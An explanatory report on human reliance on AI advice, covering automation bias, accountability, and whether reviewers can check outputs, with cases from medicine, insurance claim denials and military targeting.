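# Accountability and the ability to check when people decide with AI advice

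## Deciding with AI advice and the two risks it carries

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person makes a decision after receiving a recommendation from a computer system. Doctors use such recommendations when prescribing, judges when setting sentences, and savers when choosing pension portfolios. Engineers call the software decision support, meaning that its users should weigh the output before they decide. The two risks are that the person may be unable to tell when the advice is wrong and that, if harm follows, there may be nobody who can properly answer for the decision.

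Suppose a doctor is reading an electrocardiogram, the trace of a heart's electrical activity, and the machine has printed "atrial fibrillation" above it. This is an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, but the doctor sees a normal rhythm with a few early beats. The patient probably needs a blood thinner if the machine is right, but if the doctor is right, the drug brings a risk of bleeding and no benefit. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted mistaken computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

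### Augmentation and automation

The doctor's situation is augmentation, in which a person makes the decision and the AI informs it. If the hospital let the machine's reading trigger the prescription directly, that would be automation, in which the AI decides or acts. Whether a decision is automated depends on what people do as well as on what the procedure prescribes. If a doctor signs every printout without looking at the trace, the diagnosis is effectively automated, even if the procedure assigns it to the doctor.

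An early proposal for augmentation, Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), described a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge what the machine contributes. The proposal came partly from a log that Licklider, a psychologist, kept of his own working hours in 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, by finding information, converting data and plotting graphs. He wanted computers to take over that clerical work. They would also attempt some diagnosis, but with "a clearly secondary status". He contrasted this partnership with "semi-automatic" systems, whose designers had aimed at full automation, fallen short, and left the operators with the tasks they could not automate. Lisanne Bainbridge's later paper on automation examined the problems this causes. Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever, and conceded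 that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of its work.

Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) defined augmentation as an increase in a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. The four means it listed were artifacts, language, methodology and training. The thing to improve was therefore "a trained human being together with his artifacts, language, and methodology". On this view, a hospital that buys diagnostic software without changing its procedures or training has built only part of a system. Engelbart also counted better comprehension as a gain, alongside better solutions. A machine that prints a diagnosis without reasons can improve the solution without improving the doctor's comprehension. It also takes over a task in which Licklider wanted the computer to stay secondary, and leaves the doctor only to evaluate the result.

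### The judge-advisor experiments

Psychologists had a way of studying this structure between people well before they applied it to AI. Researchers usually trace the method, the judge-advisor system, to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. In its common form a "judge" first answers alone, then receives an advisor's answer, then gives a final one. For numerical estimates the researcher can calculate the weight of advice:

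$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

A judge first estimates a distance at 100 kilometres, hears 200 from the advisor and settles on 140. The judge has given the advice a weight of 0.4, on a scale where zero means ignoring the advice and one means adopting it outright.

People tend to give advice less weight than their own opinion. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called this egocentric discounting and attributed it to people knowing their own reasons but not the advisor's. They also found that advisors' reputations form quickly, and suggested that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

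Researchers have applied the method to AI with few changes. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a person's profile, made a yes-or-no prediction, rated their confidence, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then predicted again. The results often resemble those for human advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants each completed 32 forecasting rounds. In rounds with a single advisor, they gave an estimated weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI and 0.55 to advice from either a personal AI or a human expert. The confidence interval for the human expert ran from 0.37 to 0.71, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes a pension experiment from spring 2024 with advice from large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that answer in fluent prose. Most participants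 moved their portfolios in the recommended direction, kept considerable weight on their first choice, and often made further changes that the AI had not suggested.

In these experiments, the judge always commits to an answer before seeing the advice so that the researcher can measure a shift. This limits how well the results apply to practice, because a doctor who finds the diagnosis already printed above the trace never forms an independent first opinion. Much of the evidence also comes from laboratories. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, reviewed 143 studies and found two literatures, one of laboratory experiments and one of observation inside organisations. The weight of advice measures how far people moved, but not whether they should have.

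### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it does not flag, despite evidence against it. It produces two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes a blood thinner because of a false printout despite having a normal trace in hand. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning, as when a doctor misses a dangerous rhythm because the machine printed "normal".

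In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested both risks with 80 students in a simulated flight task. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On another six events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Blind faith in the aid is a poor explanation, since the students guessed that it was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Overall, though, the aided students did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84. An organisation that looked only at the total would see an improvement and miss that its staff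 had become worse at handling the events where the aid failed.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found the same pattern in a medical task. They asked 120 medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one clearly unsafe medicine. In a third of the scenarios the software gave no alerts, in a third it correctly flagged the unsafe medicine, and in a third it missed that medicine and flagged a safe one instead. The researchers warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to check every one against a drug reference built into the system.

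| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Left out a safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |

The column without alerts shows that students missed 49% of the dangerous prescriptions with no software to mislead them, so automation bias accounts only for the rise from 49% to 78%. The design may also exaggerate the effect somewhat, because each faulty scenario combined a danger the software missed with a false alarm that could have drawn attention away from that danger. Neither interruptions nor longer, more complicated cases made a significant difference. The students were not experienced prescribers, but the problem isn't confined to classrooms and aviation simulators. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that imperfect decision aids lead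 to both omission and commission errors.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Two further terms describe what a person did with AI advice in a particular case, regardless of why. Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. A person can over-rely without automation bias. For example, a doctor who accepts a wrong printout when the trace is too blurred to read has not ignored any evidence.

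A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how the two mistakes combine. Let *p* be the share of cases that the person gets right alone and *q* the share that the AI gets right, and suppose that their errors are independent. Let *h* be the share of right advice that the person accepts after being wrong alone, and *f* the share of wrong advice that the person accepts after being right alone. The accuracy of the final decision is then

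$$pq + p(1-q)(1-f) + (1-p)q\,h$$

The first term covers cases where both are right. The second covers the AI errors that the person resists, and the third the person's own errors that the AI corrects. (Researchers who measure reliance call *h* relative AI reliance and 1 − *f* relative self-reliance.)

Suppose a doctor is right in 70 of 100 cases and the software in 90, with both right in 63, only the software right in 27, only the doctor right in 7, and both wrong in 3. A doctor who always follows the software is right in 90. If the doctor instead uses judgement and wrongly rejects the software's advice in 3 of the 27 cases, they must catch more than 3 of the 7 software errors they could catch to do better than the software alone. So a general instruction to be more sceptical can easily make decisions worse, while the ability to tell right advice from wrong helps.

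Research on courts suggests under-reliance, though the evidence is ambiguous. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites one laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice, and several studies in which people frequently overrode such advice. In sentencing, race, age, marital status and employment all predicted departures from the recommendation, which is worrying. But an override counts as under-reliance only if the advice was right, and a judge may lawfully consider factors that a risk score leaves out.

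### Who answers for the decision

Suppose the doctor follows the false printout and the patient bleeds. The question "who is responsible?" has at least four meanings, and people who argue about it often mean different things by it.

Causal responsibility concerns what contributed to the harm, which here includes the faulty reading, the prescription and perhaps the hospital's choice of machine. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which usually depends on how much control a person had and what they knew or should have known. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear some other penalty. These can fall on different parties. A hospital may have to pay for an employee's mistake when its managers did nothing blameworthy, and a doctor may have to explain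 a death that no one could have prevented. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when no person seems to meet the conditions for responsibility. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the opposite danger, in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

The standard account of accountability comes from research on government, notably Mark Bovens's 2007 work. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, presents accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum can ask the actor for information about what the actor did, discuss it with the actor, and impose a sanction. Kun's example is Magna Carta, which allowed twenty-five elected barons to bring complaints to the king of England, demand redress and back the demand with force. For the doctor, the forum might be a senior colleague, a hospital review board or a court. Kun holds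 that there is no accountability without a sanction, but one scholar whom Kun cites would count only sanctions for failing to answer the forum's questions. Kun also quotes Bovens's point that actors who expect a bad evaluation "adjust their policies accordingly", so the prospect of questions can change a decision before anyone makes it.

The two risks meet here, because a person can fairly be held accountable for a decision based on advice only if they could have assessed that advice. A review board will ask the doctor, "Why did you prescribe this?" If the doctor could have compared the printout with the trace, the board can fairly ask what the comparison showed, and criticise the doctor if they never made it. If the doctor had no way to check, they can honestly answer only that the machine is usually right. The board then learns nothing about this patient, and if it blames the doctor, it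 does so for a mistake the doctor could not have caught.

Professionals routinely rely on instruments they cannot check. Doctors act on laboratory results without repeating the chemistry, and they still answer for the treatment, including their decision to rely on those results. They can defend that decision because someone has tested the laboratory's methods and published the error rates. If a hospital wants its doctors to rely on an AI in the same way, somebody, usually the hospital or the manufacturer, has to produce that evidence and answer for it. Asking the doctor alone to vouch for each output would put the duty on the person with the least information.

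Even when people can check advice, they don't always do so. The students in Lyell and colleagues' study could open a drug reference with one click and had clear instructions to use it, but most still made errors when the alerts went wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes both forms of automation bias as an inappropriate transfer of responsibility from the clinician's judgement to the system. In this report's terms, the clinician hands over the work of judging but still has to answer for the result.

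### How experts rank over-reliance

Specialists in AI risk rank overreliance on AI differently depending on the question they are asked. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. "Overreliance and unsafe use" came eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th by expected severity over five years, which experts rated only for risks within their own expertise.

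Neither rank applies directly to a doctor with a printout. The category is much wider than over-reliance as defined above, and includes emotional dependence on chatbots and the exploitation of users' trust. The severity scale also went up to more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds are easier to picture for security threats than for gradual changes. They are probably also hard to picture for mistakes scattered over many separate decisions. The experts did rate health care among the sectors highly vulnerable to this risk. One of them suggested that people lose their suspicion over time because generative AI is nearly accurate, and this explanation fits the experiments.

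The experts also rated how much responsibility different groups have for dealing with the 24 risks. For most of the risks, they gave users at most moderate responsibility and gave the most to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence but asked for a single rating, so a low score for users could mean that they shouldn't have to deal with a risk or that they can't. One expert wrote that organisations that buy and deploy AI systems can ignore methods that reduce over-reliance and have incentives to do so, and that they are responsible if they do.

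## Finding out whether the person can check the output

Before an organisation relies on reviewers to check an AI's output, it can find out whether they are able to. Reviewers can only check the output properly if they are competent in the subject, can see the evidence behind it, have enough time, and have the authority to disagree. If one of these is missing, more of the others rarely helps. For example, extra time won't help a doctor who can't see the electrocardiogram trace, and training won't help if a manager reverses every override.

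Psychologists who studied how groups solve problems arrived at a similar list. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) summarises work by Laughlin and Adamopoulos on when a group member with the right answer can convince the others. The group needs a shared language or mathematics and enough information to solve the problem. The other members need enough knowledge to recognise a right answer, and the member who has the answer needs the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. The list does not include authority, perhaps because the members of such groups are usually equals, whereas a reviewer at work has a manager and often a target.

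### The four conditions

Competence means being able to do the task, or at least to recognise a right answer. The direct test is to give reviewers past cases with known answers and no AI, and count how many they get right. Training alone is a poor guide, since medical students in Lyell and colleagues' study missed many unsafe prescriptions even without software. Experts and novices also respond differently to wrong advice, so the people who will do the reviewing should take the test. A quicker test is to ask reviewers which fact, if false, would overturn the recommendation. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh's June 2026 guidelines for politicians and officials, treats being unable to answer as a sign that a reviewer lacks expertise. Another sign is accepting an output because its argument seems convincing.

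Access means the reviewer can reach the evidence separately from the output. The doctor in the earlier example has access because the trace is on the same page as the printed diagnosis. A doctor who found only the words "atrial fibrillation" in an electronic record would not have it. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, set a higher standard, which they call epistemic access. Users should be able to see which evidence supports a claim and how strongly, inspect how the system found it, and contest the result. A list of citations does not guarantee any of this. To test for access, a manager can give a reviewer ten outputs and the screens they will use at work, then ask for the evidence behind each output. Where access is missing, the reviewer's written reasons tend to restate the output, and the logs show approvals of files that nobody opened.

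To find out whether reviewers have enough time, someone has to measure how long a careful check takes when there is no queue and compare that with the time the caseload allows. The clearest warning is approvals that come faster than anyone could read the file. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure and productivity targets lead people to accept output routinely instead of scrutinizing it, and that deferring to the system can be a rational response. If so, telling staff to be more careful will probably achieve little. Spatola also reports experiments in which people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. A reviewer who passes a test in the first week should therefore take it again some months later.

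A reviewer has authority if they can change the outcome without being penalised for it. A written right to override is weak evidence of this, and Spatola asks for override rights that work in practice. A manager can test this by tracing the last few disagreements with the AI to see how many extra forms and minutes each one took, who had to approve it, and whether it counted against the reviewer's targets. A reviewer who can accept with one click but must write a page to reject has less authority than the procedure suggests. An override rate near zero is also a warning sign if the organisation knows that the AI makes mistakes. But a manager can't tell from the rate alone whether reviewers lack authority, time, evidence or skill. The same limit applies when reviewers miss seeded errors, which are known mistakes that an organisation plants among real outputs to see whether reviewers catch them.

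### Five ways to check

A reviewer can check an output by redoing the task independently, tracing the claims to their sources, running a test, judging whether the output is plausible, or waiting for the outcome. The table applies these checks to four outputs: a court case cited in a legal brief, a possible tumour that software has marked on a scan, a prognosis of a 20% risk of dying within a year, and a recommendation on traffic policy.

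| | Court case | Scan | Prognosis | Traffic policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redo the task | Research the legal point afresh | Read the scan before seeing the marks | Estimate the risk separately, without knowing yet who is right | List the options and the people affected before asking the AI |
| Trace the claims | Find the case and read it | Look at the marked area and at earlier scans | Check the patient's data and the studies behind the figure | Check the figures that the argument depends on |
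| Run a test | Search for later rulings that overturn it | Order a biopsy or another kind of scan | Compare past forecasts with what happened to those patients | Run a pilot, or reword the question |
| Judge plausibility | Weak, since invented cases can sound real | Catches gross errors, such as a mark outside the organ | Catches only extreme figures | Weak, since several different answers sound sensible |
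| Wait for the outcome | The judge or the other side finds the mistake | The disease appears, perhaps too late to treat | Informative only over many patients | Takes years, and nobody sees how the rejected options would have done |

The court case is the easiest to check. Language models sometimes invent cases, and a lawyer can discover this within minutes by looking the case up. If the case exists, the lawyer still has to read it, because it may not support the claim. However, these checks find only the errors in what the AI wrote. If the AI left out the most important case, the lawyer will learn of it only by redoing the research, which takes up most of the time the AI saved.

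An independent reading of the scan is a strong check, but it takes as much work as reading the scan without the software. A biopsy gives a firmer answer, at some risk to the patient. In practice, most radiologists will look at the marked area and judge it. This is a reasonable way to reject a false alarm, but it doesn't help them find a tumour that the software failed to mark.

No one can check the prognosis on the day, and whether the patient dies within the year won't show if the 20% figure was right. Fok and Weld make the same point with two identical loan applications that receive the same recommendation, though one borrower repays and the other defaults. Someone can, however, check the tool's record. Of 100 patients who each received a 20% risk, about 20 should have died within the year, provided the forecasts didn't change their treatment. An individual doctor rarely sees enough such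 patients to do this, so the hospital or the manufacturer has to. The doctor can still make sure that the software had the right age, diagnosis and test results.

The policy recommendation mixes facts with choices about what matters. Helming and Marsh give two answers to the question "What's the best approach to reducing urban traffic congestion?" One recommends charging drivers, because it is efficient and cuts peak traffic by 15–25%. The other recommends more public transport, because it serves all income levels. Both are defensible, and both would pass a fact-check. Helming and Marsh suggest exposing the choice with a swap test, in which the user asks again with a different concern or audience and sees whether the recommendation changes. In their example, an official also lists the groups affected, and what each wants, before opening the chatbot. This redoes part of the task with little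 effort, and a colleague can later see which priorities came from the official and which from the AI. Helming and Marsh also warn against counting similar answers from several users as agreement, since the same model may have led them all to the same answer. These precautions are sensible, but the guidelines include no evidence of how many bad recommendations they catch.

### When an explanation helps

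Many AI systems explain their recommendations, often to help users decide when to trust them. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify. For a single decision, they say, it matters much less whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached its answer.

Their main example is a maze. A user asks the AI whether a path leads from the entrance to the exit. If it answers only "yes", the user must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the user can check whether the line crosses a wall. Computer scientists know many problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. One is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour every point in a network so that no two connected points match. The search can take exponentially long, but checking a finished colouring only requires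 looking at each connection once.

The same style of explanation can help a person check one answer but not another. Suppose an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace. The user can check the answer by reading that sentence. But if the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the user still has to read the whole review, because the reviewer may conclude outside the highlights that the film was terrible.

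Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 experimental comparisons. They look for synergy (they call it complementary performance), meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone. In five of the comparisons the explanation allowed verification, and all five produced synergy. Of the other 24, 21 produced no synergy. The remaining three did, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already known when they did. The evidence would be stronger if someone had classified the explanations first.

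They also calculate how much easy checking can help. Suppose a person identifies images correctly half the time, and an AI is right only 10% of the time but explains itself so well that the person always recognises a right answer. The person accepts those answers and identifies the rest alone, for an accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 55%, which is higher than either achieves alone. The example assumes that checking is perfect and ignores the time it takes.

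Even in the maze example, a drawn path doesn't always let the user check the answer. If the path crosses a wall, the user knows it is wrong, but another path may exist. If the user needs to find the nearest of three exits, a path to one exit gives almost no information about the other two. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to all three would help, although the user would still have to trust that each path is the shortest. No explanation can fully verify an answer that depends on the future, such as a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend.

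Other explanations help by exposing a flaw in the AI's reasoning. If software diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a smudge outside the lung, a radiologist has good reason to distrust it. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare, because an AI is often wrong for a reason that looks sensible. It can also be right for a bad reason, in which case a user who spots the flaw may reject a correct answer. Either way, the radiologist must read the scan from scratch.

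### Fluent text and the skill that checking needs

When experienced managers review a person's work, they read more closely where the writing is vague or misuses a technical term, because this suggests that the writer did not understand the subject. This shortcut works because people usually need to know a subject to write about it precisely. A language model can write just as smoothly when it is wrong, so reviewers can't rely on its style to find the passages that need attention. Karnatak and colleagues cite research in which users took fluent, confident presentation as a sign of credibility even when it was unrelated to accuracy.

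Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, observed 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, who thought aloud while using AI to explore and summarise scientific papers. The AI's confident tone made it harder for them to tell which outputs most needed checking, and they struggled to trace where the content had come from. They devised their own checks, which often added mental effort to a task the tools were meant to make easier. The study is small and qualitative, so it doesn't measure how often they missed errors. A busy official with an unfamiliar topic would probably find checking harder than these participants did, because they had research training and were working in areas close to their own.

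In *HAIF*, a proposed method for managing teams that use AI, Bara (2026) describes a "validation paradox". Organisations adopt AI to relieve their most skilled people, but checking its output takes those same skills. An AI can write a 20-page report in seconds, while a person may need hours to validate it. Bara adds that polished AI work gets less scrutiny than human work, even though it needs more. The method has not been tested in the field. The paradox also applies more to some outputs than to others. A clerk can confirm that a cited case exists, but it takes a lawyer to decide whether the case supports the argument. An organisation can save its experts' time by separating the two checks, as long as nobody takes the clerk's approval to mean that the case supports the argument.

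### What a check costs

Suppose an AI is wrong in 4% of its outputs, and a six-minute check catches 70% of the errors. For 1,000 outputs, reviewers spend 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, and catch 28 of the 40 errors. Each error they catch therefore costs

$$\frac{6}{0.04 \times 0.70} \approx 214 \text{ minutes}$$

Checking every output is worthwhile when a missed error would do more harm than losing about 214 minutes of work. An unnecessary blood thinner clearly meets that threshold and a spelling mistake in an internal memo clearly doesn't, although minutes are a crude way to measure harm such as a haemorrhage.

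This assumes that reviewers never reject a right answer. If they wrongly overturned 1% of the 960 correct outputs, they would create about 10 new errors, and the threshold would rise to about 326 minutes if those errors did as much harm as the ones they caught. The threshold is also higher for a weak check. It is 750 minutes for a reviewer who skims for plausibility and catches 20% of errors in the same six minutes. It rises as the AI improves too, to about 857 minutes at an error rate of 1%. Bara expects organisations to find oversight harder to justify as AI gets better, and for low-stakes work they may be right to cut it.

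The calculation also depends on whose losses it includes. An organisation pays for its reviewers' time, but a missed error often harms a patient, customer or citizen. A manager who counts only the organisation's own losses will underestimate how often checking is worthwhile.

A check worth making still needs enough staff. A reviewer with seven hours a day to check 150 outputs has 420 ÷ 150 = 2.8 minutes for each, less than half of what the six-minute check needs. The organisation could assign a second reviewer and part of a third, or have the one reviewer check 70 outputs properly and pass the other 80 unchecked. A day's 150 outputs contain six errors on average. Checking 70 at random would catch about two of them, and checking all 150 would catch about four. If the organisation can predict in which outputs an error would do the most harm, checking those first is better than choosing at random.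 It should avoid recording 150 reviews when there was time for only 70.

### Cigna's claim denials

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how the American health insurer Cigna rejected some claims. Its system, PxDx, compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered the test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor to be denied. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patient files, and one former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took only 10 seconds.

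The caseload alone would have ruled out a careful review. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Someone who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had 9.5 seconds for each. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. The reviewers were doctors, so they were presumably competent to check the claims, but they lacked the time and, according to the former employees, never looked at the evidence.

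One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the blood draw, an outside reviewer read the medical file and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of complaints would have been weak evidence that the denials were right. Lawmakers later pointed to a different Cigna process, which handled requests for approval before treatment under its Medicare Advantage plans. ProPublica reported that patients appealed about one in five of those denials and won about 80% of the appeals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 80% can't be applied to the denials that nobody contested.

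Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a fuller rebuttal, Cigna described PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes and uses no algorithms, AI or machine learning. It said that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims PxDx reviews are paid automatically, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all claims. It also said that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a claim with an updated code. In a July 2023 statement, Cigna said inaccurate portrayals could cause confusion about how the process works.

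Cigna may well be right that PxDx is not AI, but that makes little difference to whether its doctors were reviewing anything. A doctor can't apply medical judgement to a claim in 1.2 seconds, and if matching codes is enough to settle the claim, the decision is automated and the doctor's signature adds nothing. Cigna says its medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match, but Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that such claims are "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

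Patients have sued Cigna. Courthouse News reported that a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed in March 2025, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate whether a procedure was necessary. Both sides were still collecting evidence when they filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August to adjust the timetable, and the trial is scheduled for November 2027.

### AI in military targeting

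In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported, citing intelligence sources, that the Israeli military used an AI system called Lavender to identify people in Gaza as targets for assassination (Fortune, 2024). The report, as Longreads (2024) quotes it, said that officers could adopt Lavender's lists without having to examine the underlying intelligence or the reasons for a selection. One source described the human reviewer as a "rubber stamp" who spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly making sure that the target was male. That check would catch a woman whom the system had marked by mistake, but it couldn't show whether a man belonged to Hamas.

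The Israeli military replied that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law, as The Conversation reported. It also rejected "outright" the claim that its AI tools served a policy of killing tens of thousands of people, according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). Both accounts could be accurate, because the military described what the rules required and the anonymous sources described what people did. Records of how long each approval took and which files the analyst opened would help show whether analysts examined the targets independently.

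The main American system is Maven, which began as software for recognising people and vehicles in images. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that during a 2019 raid in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in a strike, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander had to judge who was in it in the middle of a raid. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi argues that there is no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

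Maven has since grown into a platform, built by Palantir, that staff use to plan strikes. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. That was ten times what had been possible before, and works out to one target every 86 seconds. This isn't the review time per target, because many people work in parallel and much of the review may have happened earlier. Calculating the review time would require the number of reviewers and the hours they spent.

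On that first day, American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

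There was evidence of the mistake. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and in 2019 an American analyst noted the changes in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. These details come from US officials, in American reporting summarised by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026). The Decoder also names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures that investigators found. An earlier account, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, observed that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite photographs. More time with the same file would probably not have saved the school, because the reviewers needed access to the note or an instruction to compare the images.

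The officials nevertheless listed overreliance on AI among the preventable failures. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, the staff relied on a check that nobody had agreed to provide. The Pentagon has not released its review, so outsiders can't tell how much this misunderstanding contributed.

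In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI could cut processes from hours or days to seconds, RTÉ reported. His statement leaves open whether those people have the time and evidence to use that authority. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* raised the concern that officers who review every target may still rely too much on the system. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

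Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, as The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported. This could help if the software finds records like the 2019 note and shows them to the reviewers. If it only labels a target "verified", the reviewers will have a second output to check and no more evidence than before.

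## Measuring whether users tell good advice from bad

Reviewers can have the competence, evidence, time and authority to check an AI's output and still accept wrong advice and reject correct advice. Organisations usually know how often their reviewers agree with the AI and how often the final decisions turn out to be right, but neither figure measures whether reviewers can tell good advice from bad.

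### Why agreement and accuracy mislead

In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) imagine two reviewers who each accept an AI's recommendation in seven of ten yes-or-no decisions. The AI is right in seven of the ten. The first reviewer accepts the seven right recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, so all ten decisions are right. The second accepts all three wrong recommendations and four right ones, and overrides the other three right ones, so only four decisions are right.

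Accuracy is more informative, but it can rise without anyone getting better at judging advice. Suppose the AI is right in 70% of cases, and a reviewer who can't tell right advice from wrong accepts 70% of it at random. The reviewer will be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases on average. If the reviewer accepts more advice after a training course, but still can't judge it, their expected accuracy will rise towards the AI's 70% but not above it.

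Schoeffer and colleagues also compare two hypothetical changes to such a system that each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, reviewers accept the AI's advice 30% of the time instead of 50%, and all the advice they accept is right. With the second, they accept the advice 90% of the time, and they are wrong whenever they override it. A manager who saw only the accuracy figures would think the two changes equally good.

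*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately. The most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions, reported in 16 experiments. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI.

### The eight combinations

To see how advice affected a decision, a researcher needs to know whether the user was right before seeing the advice, whether the AI was right, and whether the final answer was right. There are eight possible combinations. The table codes each one in the order user, AI, final answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

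| Code | User alone | AI | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | The AI confirmed a right answer |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | The user dropped a right answer that the AI shared |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | The user resisted wrong advice |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The user gave up a right answer for a wrong one |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | The AI corrected the user |
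| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | The user rejected right advice |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | The user found the right answer despite both |
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Nobody found the right answer |

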